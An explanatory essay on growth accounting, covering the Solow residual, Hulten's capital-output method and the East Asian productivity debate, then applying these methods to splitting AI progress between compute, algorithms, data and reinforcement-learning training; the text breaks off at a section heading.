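The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956, because it contains everything the measured inputs don't explain. That includes new technology, better management, measurement errors and missing inputs. The residual can also understate technical progress. Estimates showed China's total factor productivity growth slowing, but Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi argued in 2005 that technology was still improving and that badly allocated capital was offsetting part of the gain.

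In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches proposed that the residual should disappear if economists measured everything carefully. They separated types of workers and machines, so that a shift towards educated workers counted as more labour. They also used electricity consumption to adjust for how intensively firms ran their equipment. These changes almost eliminated the residual. Edward Denison replied in 1972 that much of the difference from his own estimates came from the electricity adjustment and the choice of years. Without that adjustment, and over the same years as his estimates, their residual was far from zero.

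Economists can sometimes explain most of a residual by estimating the production function statistically. Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri did this for the US electrical machinery industry, where the residual averaged 1.99% a year from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 35% of it to technical innovation, so treating the whole residual as technology would have overstated innovation almost threefold. They attributed another 42% to economies of scale and 21% to the costs of adjusting inputs, which left 2% unexplained.

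National statistical offices still publish the residual, usually as multifactor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began in 1983, and *Productivity Indexes and National Statistics* (Diewert and Fox, 2019) lists Canada, Australia, the UK and New Zealand among the countries that have followed. The figures are useful for spotting changes. In the United States the residual fell from 2.1% a year in 1948–73 to 0.3% in 1973–96, while the growth of capital barely slowed. Economists could use these figures to narrow their search for the reason, although Hulten found no agreement on what it was.

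### Two ways to divide 2% growth

Suppose output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2% a year, and capital receives a third of income. The standard method multiplies capital's 2% growth by a third, which credits capital with 0.67 percentage points, a third of the growth in output per worker, and leaves 1.33 for technology.

The same production function can also give capital nothing. The simplest function with constant income shares is the Cobb–Douglas function, Q = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is capital's share. Dividing both sides by L gives

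Q/L = A × (K/L)^α,

which is the version behind the standard method. It can be rearranged to contain capital per unit of output instead of capital per worker:

Q/L = A^(1/(1−α)) × (K/Q)^(α/(1−α)).

When α is a third, the exponents are 3/2 and 1/2. Capital and output grow at the same rate in this example, so K/Q stays constant and contributes nothing. Technology contributes 3/2 × 1.33, which is the full 2 points.

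Economists rearrange the equation because technology also affects how much capital there is. When technology improves, output rises, and if people keep investing the same fraction of it, the capital stock rises as well. Hulten calls this induced accumulation. The capital-output method credits it to technology and counts only capital growth in excess of output growth as a separate contribution.

The difference is easier to see over 35 years, because 2% growth doubles both output and capital per worker in that time. Here are the four cells for capital and technology, with initial output per worker set to 100.

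| | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Old capital per worker | 100 | 159 |
| Doubled capital per worker | 126 | 200 |

On the log scale, capital gets exactly a third of the increase in either order. But to reach the cell with 126, the economy would have had to double its capital while output rose by only 26%, which would have required people to invest a much larger fraction of their output. An economy that started in a steady state would have stayed at 100 if people had kept investing the same fraction without new technology. With new technology and the same fraction, it reaches 200. The standard method divides credit between technology and the capital stock, while the capital-output method divides it between technology and people's willingness to invest, which doesn't change in this example.

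The standard residual is useful for measuring how far the production function has shifted, meaning how much more output a country gets from the same machines and hours of work. It leaves out the machines that firms buy because of new technology, which may also matter to a government deciding whether to fund research. Hulten distinguishes the size of the residual from its importance for growth. In the United States from 1948 to 1966, the residual accounted for 1.42 percentage points of the 4.15% annual growth, or 34%. When Hulten added the induced capital, technology's share rose to 64%.

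Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare used the capital-output method in 1997 to study why some countries are richer than others. They preferred it because a country with better technology accumulates more capital per worker even if it invests the same fraction of its output. In their comparison of 98 countries, productivity accounted for half or more of the variation in output per worker. Productivity and capital intensity were still correlated, so they assigned half of the covariance to each, a convention like the equal division in the Shapley value.

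The claim that technology deserves all the credit for growth applies only to the long run. If technical progress stopped tomorrow, output would keep growing for a while, because investment would still exceed the amount needed to replace worn-out machines. Capital would eventually level off at a higher ratio to output than before.

The capital-output method also assumes that technology leads to investment, not the reverse. But some new technology reaches a factory only inside new machines, so slower investment would delay it. RBA (1995), a discussion from the Reserve Bank of Australia's annual conference, lists this among several ways that inputs and productivity depend on each other, although the usual measurements treat them as independent.

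Endogenous growth theory, which Paul Romer and Robert Lucas developed in the 1980s, can give capital all the credit. In one version, a firm that invests in machines or knowledge also raises the output of other firms. Suppose employment is constant and each 1% increase in capital raises output by 1%, a third of it through the capital's owners and two thirds through these spillovers. Capital growth of 2% then produces all of the 2% output growth, including the part that the standard method leaves in the residual. Capital's share of the same growth is a third by the standard method, zero by the capital-output method and 100% if this theory is right.

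Income shares and growth rates are the same under all three answers, so they can't show which is right, though evidence about what drives investment and invention could. Hulten considered whether this version of the theory could explain the productivity slowdown, and found that neither a fall in investment nor weaker spillovers fitted the evidence well.

### Nelson's cake

Richard Nelson objected to dividing growth among its causes. In *Research on Productivity Growth and Productivity Differences* (1981), he called the theory behind most productivity research "superficial and to some degree even misleading". His best-known argument compares growth to a cake. A baker can find out how a little more flour would change the cake, but it would be silly to say that flour produced 30% of it, water 5% and the baker's skill 10%. Nelson thought that capital, labour and technology were complements in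 the same way, so it was meaningless to assign each a separate share of growth.

Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, apply the objection to a common misreading of growth accounts. Crediting three quarters of growth to capital and labour doesn't mean that growth would have been three quarters as fast without technical change, because firms would have had much less reason to invest. In the 2% example, the standard method credits capital with a third of growth, but without technical change output per worker would not have grown at all in the long run.

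Solow's approach is partly defensible because interactions matter much less when changes are small. Suppose output is the product of two causes that both start at 1. If both double, output rises from 1 to 4, and one of the three extra units is due to the interaction. If both instead rise by 1%, output rises by 2.01%, and the interaction accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of that. Crediting each cause with its marginal effect then leaves out almost nothing, so marginal products are reasonable weights for a single year's growth, even when capital and labour complement each other.

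The defence fails when inputs must be combined in fixed proportions. If a cake needs 200 grams of flour for every two eggs, a baker with exactly those amounts gains nothing from one more gram of flour, but gets a smaller cake with one gram less. Flour then has no single marginal product to use as a weight, however small the change. Real economies are more flexible, at least over several years, because firms can replace some workers with machines.

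### When the path matters

Solow's account of forty years of growth adds up many small changes, and the totals for capital and technology can depend on the path the economy took. In an invented economy, output per worker is k^α, where k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income. Capital per worker rises from 1 unit to 16, and new technology raises α from a quarter to a half, so output per worker rises from 1 to 4.

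If the economy accumulates capital first, output doubles, because 16^¼ is 2. The new technology then doubles it again, so an index of total factor productivity that began at 100 ends at 200. If the technology comes first, output does not change at first, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The new capital then raises output from 1 to 4. Since capital now receives half of income, growth accounting credits it with the whole increase, and the index stays at 100. Shorter time steps would not remove the discrepancy, because both calculations are exact.

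An economy could also adopt the technology first, accumulate the capital, abandon the technology and then run down the capital. It would end where it began, but its productivity index would have fallen from 100 to 50. Hulten warns that repeated cycles of this kind could give the index any value.

Path dependence disappears if technical change is neutral. The log of output is then the log of A plus a part that depends only on capital and labour, so any path between the same two points gives the same total for each. Hulten proved in 1973 that the index is unique only if an aggregate production function exists whose marginal products match the prices in the calculation. If technical change works only by making labour more productive, the residual may still depend on the path, but the residual divided by labour's income share does not. The capital-output method uses this corrected figure.

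Franklin Fisher showed in 1965 that a whole economy has a single production function essentially only if every plant has the same one, apart from a constant multiplier. No real economy meets this condition, so some path dependence is always possible, and a published index describes the path a country actually took. Each year's figure may still be a good estimate of that year's marginal effects, just as 10 and 60 sacks were the true gains for the farmer who fertilised before irrigating.

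Official data arrive once a year, not continuously, so statisticians often weight each input's growth by the average of its income shares at the start and end of the period. Erwin Diewert proved in 1976 that this method, the Törnqvist index, is exact for a flexible production function called the translog. For that function, it also gives each input the same credit as a Shapley value calculated on the log scale.

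Comparisons between countries involve a similar average. The Malmquist index is based on how much country A would produce with country B's technology and how much B would produce with A's. If A's output would halve and B's would double, A's technology is twice as productive by both measures. If A's output would halve but B's would rise by only 50%, the measures are 2 and 1.5, and the index is their geometric mean, about 1.73. This is again the log-scale Shapley value, since it averages technology's effect over the two countries' inputs.

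### Singapore's missing productivity

Growth accounting drew wide public attention because of East Asia. From the 1960s to 1990, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew at rates with almost no precedent, and many economists attributed this growth to their success in catching up with foreign technology. Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, found that their productivity growth had been ordinary by the standards of rich and Latin American countries. Investment as a share of output had doubled, tripled or even quadrupled. The table gives average annual growth in percent, and each input's contribution in percentage points, from the version Young published in 1995.

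| | Output growth | Capital | Labour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Singapore's residual accounts for 2% of its growth. Paul Krugman popularized the result in 1994 by comparing East Asia with the Soviet Union, whose rapid growth had also come from adding inputs and had then faded. If each new machine adds less output than the last, growth based on capital must eventually slow. Singapore's government responded by setting a target of 2% annual growth in total factor productivity.

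Part of the ensuing dispute was about data. In 2002 Chang-Tai Hsieh estimated productivity from prices instead of quantities. The value of output equals wages plus payments to capital, so the residual must also equal

s_L × growth of real wages + s_K × growth of the real return to capital.

This is the dual method, and it gives the same answer as Solow's method if the data are consistent. About half of Singapore's income went to capital. With a residual of only 0.2%, real wage growth of 3% a year would have required the return to capital to fall by 2.6% a year, or by almost half over 24 years.

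Hsieh found instead, using market data, that the return to capital in Singapore had stayed roughly constant. This put productivity growth more than 2 percentage points a year above the standard estimate. The gap was about 1 point for Taiwan and small for South Korea and Hong Kong. Hsieh concluded that financial controls, taxes, risk and investment subsidies could not explain Singapore's gap. The national accounts may have overstated investment, or the market rates may not have reflected what most of Singapore's capital earned, and better data could in principle settle the question.

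The choice between the standard and capital-output methods is a separate issue. The table below shows technology's share of Singapore's growth under each method, first with Young's residual and then with one 2 points higher, in line with Hsieh's result.

| Residual | Standard method | Capital-output method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 2% | 5% |
| 2.2% a year | 25% | 51% |

With capital's share at a half, the capital-output method doubles the credit for technology, but Singapore's residual is so close to zero that the credit remains very small. The choice of data matters much more there than the choice of method. The method does matter for the other three economies. Hulten reports calculations with T. N. Srinivasan in which the residual accounts for about a third of their growth by the standard method and nearly half when induced capital is credited to technology.

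Hulten argues that Krugman's forecast ignored induced capital. That criticism is weaker for Singapore if Young's data are right. The capital-output method, applied to Young's figures, attributes about 5.8 points of the 8.7% growth to labour, 2.5 to a rising capital-output ratio and 0.4 to technology. The method shifts credit away from capital, but mostly to labour. Singapore could not indefinitely keep raising the fraction of output it invested or expanding its labour input at that rate, so a slowdown was likely under either convention.

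Richard Nelson and Howard Pack raised a different objection in 1999. Income shares in East Asia had stayed fairly constant although capital per worker had risen enormously. Nelson and Pack suggested that new technology had favoured capital over labour and so kept capital's share from falling. Nelson had already argued in *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting* (1973) that an account meant to separate technology from accumulation should use the income shares that would have existed without technical change. If capital's share would have fallen without that change, the standard method gives capital too much weight and makes the residual too small.

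This could matter, but probably not enough to close Singapore's gap. Young's figures imply that capital grew by about 11.2% a year and labour by 5.8%. Reducing capital's weight from 50% to 40% would raise the residual from 0.2% to about 0.7%. Raising the residual to 2.2% would require a weight of 13%. National accounts can't show the correct weight, because it is the one capital would have had in a hypothetical economy, so economists have to infer it from how easily firms can substitute machines for workers.

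Lawrence Lau and Jong-Il Kim avoided income shares by estimating a production function from data on these four economies and five rich countries. They tested the usual growth-accounting assumptions and rejected them. But their estimates of productivity growth were even lower than Young's, at zero in all four economies. Dropping the assumption of competitive markets therefore doesn't necessarily increase the share of growth credited to technology.

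Even an accurate residual wouldn't show why productivity rose. Young had earlier found that productivity accounted for about a third of Hong Kong's growth and none of Singapore's, and attributed the difference to Hong Kong's free markets and Singapore's industrial policy. Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that Hong Kong was also the trading gateway to mainland China. Its productivity might have grown because of booming demand from China, one of the least free economies in the region, rather than because of its own free markets.

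Felipe and McCombie find that most discussions of growth still contrast accumulation with productivity, and that criticism of the original East Asian estimates has had little influence. They want economists to stop dividing growth this way and study other things, such as the products a country can make. Their case is strong against reading Singapore's 5.6 points as the growth that capital would have produced by itself, but weaker against the marginal effects from which economists calculate those points. A government considering another power station still needs to know how much more output it would bring.

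## Compute and algorithms in AI progress

A language model can improve because its developer trains it with more computing power, or because the developer uses that power better. Researchers who divide the credit between the two have borrowed from growth accounting. They measure compute and attribute roughly everything else to algorithms. Growth accounting usually weights inputs by their shares of income, but algorithms have no income share, so researchers have to estimate the production function statistically instead.

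### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Researchers usually measure the trained model's performance by its loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token in text it hasn't seen. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

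In this field the production function is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

That law has no place for better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made one by adding a time trend. They replaced N and D with effective quantities,

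N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. If a is 0.7, a model published one year later performs as if it had twice as many parameters. Effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so it grows even if nobody buys another chip. Like Solow's residual, the trend absorbs anything that improves over time and isn't in the measured inputs. Ho and colleagues note that this includes cleaner training text, and perhaps more favourable ways of running the tests.

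The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single innovation. It is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. On a graph of performance against compute, this is the horizontal distance between the curves for the two methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress in general as a horizontal shift of this kind. The vertical distance is how much better the new method performs with the same compute, and it need not grow with the horizontal distance.

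### Two splits of the same progress

Ho and colleagues fitted their law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new results on three standard collections of text. They compared around 90 versions of the law. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, these improvements were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

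On the log scale, a million is 6 powers of ten and 22,000 is 4.3, so physical compute gets 58% of the total. Ho and colleagues round this up to "slightly under two-thirds". But the share is uncertain. If physical compute doubles every six months, as they assume, its share is 58% with the central estimate of algorithmic progress and ranges from 43% to 70% across that estimate's interval.

They also calculated Shapley values to divide the fall in predicted perplexity between pairs of models among four contributors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently models use each. The table combines the first two as scaling and the last two as algorithms. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, processes text one token at a time, and an LSTM is an RNN with a better memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage at once.

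| Contrast | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

So scaling's share ranges from 59% to 93% under the same fitted law, while the log calculation puts it at 58%. The shares differ partly because of the scale used to measure performance. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 5%, starting from a loss of 5. With a million-fold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, the perplexities are as follows.

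| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 148 | 55 |
| New compute | 39 | 19 |

Perplexity falls by 129 in total. Compute gets 84% of the credit for the fall if it is added first and 28% if it comes second, because whichever improvement comes first is made to a poor model and removes most of the perplexity. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives compute 56%. If progress is measured by the log of the loss instead, compute gets 58% in either order.

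In this example, using perplexity makes the order matter a great deal but barely changes the average, and if anything lowers compute's share. The change of scale alone therefore doesn't explain figures like 81% and 93%. The choice of what to compare probably explains more. The 58% assumes that compute grew at its average rate for nine years, whereas the Shapley table compares particular models, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was unusually large for its time. The law accounts for algorithmic progress only through the publication date, so a large jump in size over a short period is credited almost entirely to scaling. If compute grew a thousandfold in three years while efficiency improved at the estimated rate, about twentyfold, compute's share on the log scale would be 70%.

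Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the approach for image recognition in 2022. Ho and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley values attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. These ranges are too wide to show which factor contributed most.

All these splits depend on combinations of compute and algorithms that nobody observed. For example, no one trained a 2012 network with as many parameters and as much text as GPT-3. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested such combinations in 2020 for programs that solve logic problems. They ran modern programs on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so neither hardware nor software clearly contributed more. Ho and colleagues had only the models that people had chosen to train, in which bigger compute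 budgets and better algorithms mostly arrived together. They also did not observe a gain anywhere near 22,000.

### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new components to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern Transformer with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

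Each part gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87. AdamW, a modern training procedure, gave 1.67 compared with a simpler one. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17. Changes to how the step size varies during training made less than 5% difference.

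Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the gains from each change measured separately gives 21.7. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from four changes to the Transformer since 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7, which makes the discrepancy much smaller.

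The ablations suggest that the improvements depend on one another rather than duplicate one another. Removing one part from a finished model measures that part's contribution as if it had been added last. When causes need each other, the separate losses together exceed the total gain, as on the fully treated field. If the parts were duplicates, removing any one of them would hardly matter, and the separate gains would multiply to less than the total. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts were not built for that engine.

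### Gains that grow with compute

Even multiplied together, the gains from ablations fall far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some innovations are worth more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted the best results of each type to

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with the four older parts and 0.067 for the LSTM.

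If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute of the new model. The gain is constant if the exponents are equal, as they nearly are for the two Transformers, and grows with compute if b is larger than a. For example, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of 77.

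This is an interaction between compute and architecture, and like any interaction, it depends on the scale. The fitted curves give these losses, although the second row is extrapolated far beyond the experiments.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.26 | 4.70 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.23 | 2.68 |

Switching to the Transformer lowers the loss by 0.56 in the first row and 0.55 in the second, so there is practically no interaction in terms of loss. Compute accounts for 78 or 79% of the improvement, depending on which change is counted first. To match the Transformer, however, an LSTM would need roughly 15 times as much compute in the first row and well over 1,000 times as much in the second. The curves flatten as compute grows, so closing the same gap in loss takes a much larger multiple of compute. If progress is measured as the log of the compute an LSTM would need, compute's share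 is just under two thirds when it is counted first and nearly nine tenths when it is counted second. The two reductions in loss are nearly equal partly by coincidence, since the gap is about 0.64 halfway between these two compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues had worked out for a model called Chinchilla, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the Transformer and the better balance together account for 88%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of only 20, less than the 32 that Moore's law would give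 in ten years.

The total of 3,360 is the weakest number in the paper. The 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Keeping the other fitted coefficients fixed instead gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 lies inside both ranges, so the experiments don't refute it. The conclusion that the two large changes account for most of the gain is more robust, and held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

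The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long considered the simpler training procedure in the ablations inherently worse for Transformers, until later work found settings that made the difference very small. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, but better settings for large LSTMs could still narrow the gap in slope. They also didn't test the choice of training data, and they took their figure for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, from other studies.

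The historical data did not clearly reveal the changing slopes. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their law in which the exponents vary, and these fitted almost as well as their preferred version. The data can still yield a halving time, but because they can't separate a constant gain from a growing one, they can't show whether a small laboratory would enjoy the same progress as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill that the link between budgets and measured efficiency has inflated the estimates by about a factor of ten.

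### Progress of 63% a year, or none

When the gain from a better algorithm depends on compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same algorithms but more compute each time. The compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer shows no progress, since the gain stays at a factor of 2.

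Zero and 63% are both correct measurements in this example. The rate is zero because the developer invents nothing after the first year, while the 63% measures how quickly a company that had kept using LSTMs would be falling behind. A rate of algorithmic progress is incomplete without a named reference, just as a heritability is incomplete without a named population. The curve of loss against compute for each algorithm, like a norm of reaction, contains the information needed to calculate either rate.

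Companies probably measure algorithmic gains against a more recent reference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. The company could also train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget. If matching that model with the old algorithms would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the factor would be 2.5.

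These two calculations make a sequential split in opposite orders. Effective compute grew tenfold, and on the log scale algorithms get 52% of that growth if they are counted second and 40% if they are counted first. Davidson wants the latter calculation because he is asking whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. An innovation that works well only with next year's chips would help less in that situation. He guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, in which case the two answers are close, but they would be far apart if the comparison were with a ten-year-old LSTM.

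### Is it mostly data?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han split algorithmic progress into better training recipes and better training text. They studied pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, including old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text. This fills in the cells that Ho and colleagues had to predict.

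Patel and Han judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because losses aren't comparable when the training text changes. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7, so data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain on the log scale. They also found that the two hardly interact, since a statistical model that only adds their effects explains 88% of the variance in scores across their grid of recipes and datasets. The remaining 12% contains both interaction and random noise, and there could also be an interaction that appears only in much larger models.

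Patel and Han's result seems to contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues, who credit most progress to the Transformer, but each may be right for the comparison it makes. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their baseline includes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so they could not credit any progress to better data.

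The two studies also use "data" to mean different things. Ho and colleagues count training on more text as scaling, and in their Shapley table it contributes 32 of the 81 points between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3. Patel and Han mean better text at the same compute, which Ho and colleagues would have counted as algorithmic progress. Someone who read both headlines could easily mistake this difference in meaning for evidence that data had gone from a minor contributor to the main one.

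Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing crashes, instability and memory shortages. Their experiments can't detect this benefit because they use a small, fixed budget. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

Growth accounting has the same difficulty when technology leads firms to buy more machines. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example from chip engineering. Engineers need a great deal of ingenuity to keep larger clusters of faster chips busy. If they only hold steady the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work, an outside observer will record rapid growth in compute and no algorithmic progress. Under the convention of the capital-output method, some of that compute growth would be credited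 to better engineering.

### Anthropic's claim

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he supported this by disclosing that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

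Discussing the claim in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The ceiling alone also isn't enough to calculate compute's share of progress. That requires knowing an earlier model's compute and how much of each year's improvement the extra compute would have produced.

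On the log scale, algorithms get more than half the credit whenever they multiply effective compute faster than new chips do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that algorithmic progress was somewhat below threefold a year measured by loss, but about 4.5-fold measured by useful tasks such as programming. Combined with 4.1-fold growth in compute, those guesses give algorithms less than 44% of the credit measured by loss and about 52% measured by useful tasks. If Anthropic's compute budgets grew more slowly than 4.1-fold a year, its algorithms would get a larger share.

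Kaplan's conclusion and that of Ho and colleagues can both be true. Kaplan's claim is about capabilities over the last few years, and he counts the compute used to train each model. Ho and colleagues split predicted perplexity over a period when budgets grew enormously. If Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" means everything except compute, it includes better data, so Patel and Han's result doesn't contradict him either.

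Kaplan's accounting also leaves out the compute used to develop the algorithms, although he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because researchers need it to test their ideas. In a related dispute, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute separately lowers AI's share to less than half.

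One model Tadepalli uses makes research progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company responds by doubling its research compute, progress doubles. On the log scale, AI gets 55% of the credit for that doubling if the extra compute counts as a separate cause, and 100% if it counts as a consequence of AI. Tadepalli treats the extra compute as a separate cause, whereas Hulten gave technology the credit for machines that firms bought because of it. Someone deciding whether to restrict research compute needs Tadepalli's version, because a restriction would block the extra compute regardless of why the company wanted it.

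The measure of performance may matter more than any of this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of capability did not speed up to match.

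Capabilities can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so apportioning credit by loss gives that stage none. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from different test set-ups, so a three-point gap may mean little, but o3's twelve-point lead despite its higher loss is harder to dismiss.

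## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: the published splits

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers make them with RL training, reinforcement learning that rewards a language model for correct answers after its initial training. The trained model usually scores higher than the base model it started from, but it also writes much more. Two analyses from 2025 use the same test results for the same two Claude models to estimate how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the extra writing. One attributes about half the improvement to each cause, while the other attributes 82% to the extra writing on one test and 92% on another.

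### How training makes answers longer

In RL training, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers the developer knows. A program checks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. If long attempts succeed more often than short ones, training makes long attempts more common without anyone having to specify a length.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, with no other post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's average response length and test performance both rose during training. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that words suggesting a model is checking its work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent over the same training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally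 between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

A model that learns to check its work reasons better, but it also writes more, because it does the checking in writing. This makes it hard to separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of longer output. The usual theoretical explanation for why length helps is that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a longer chain of reasoning lets it solve harder problems. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses models whose original training text included only a small fraction of worked solutions. It suggests that the growth in length during RL training is itself a form of learning.

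Developers can still control length separately, at least in part. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that penalise longer correct answers or filter the model's attempts by length. It also cites evidence that, for a given model and question, very short and very long attempts are less often correct. It therefore makes sense to ask what training and extra length would each have achieved without the other.

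### Half each, measured in compute

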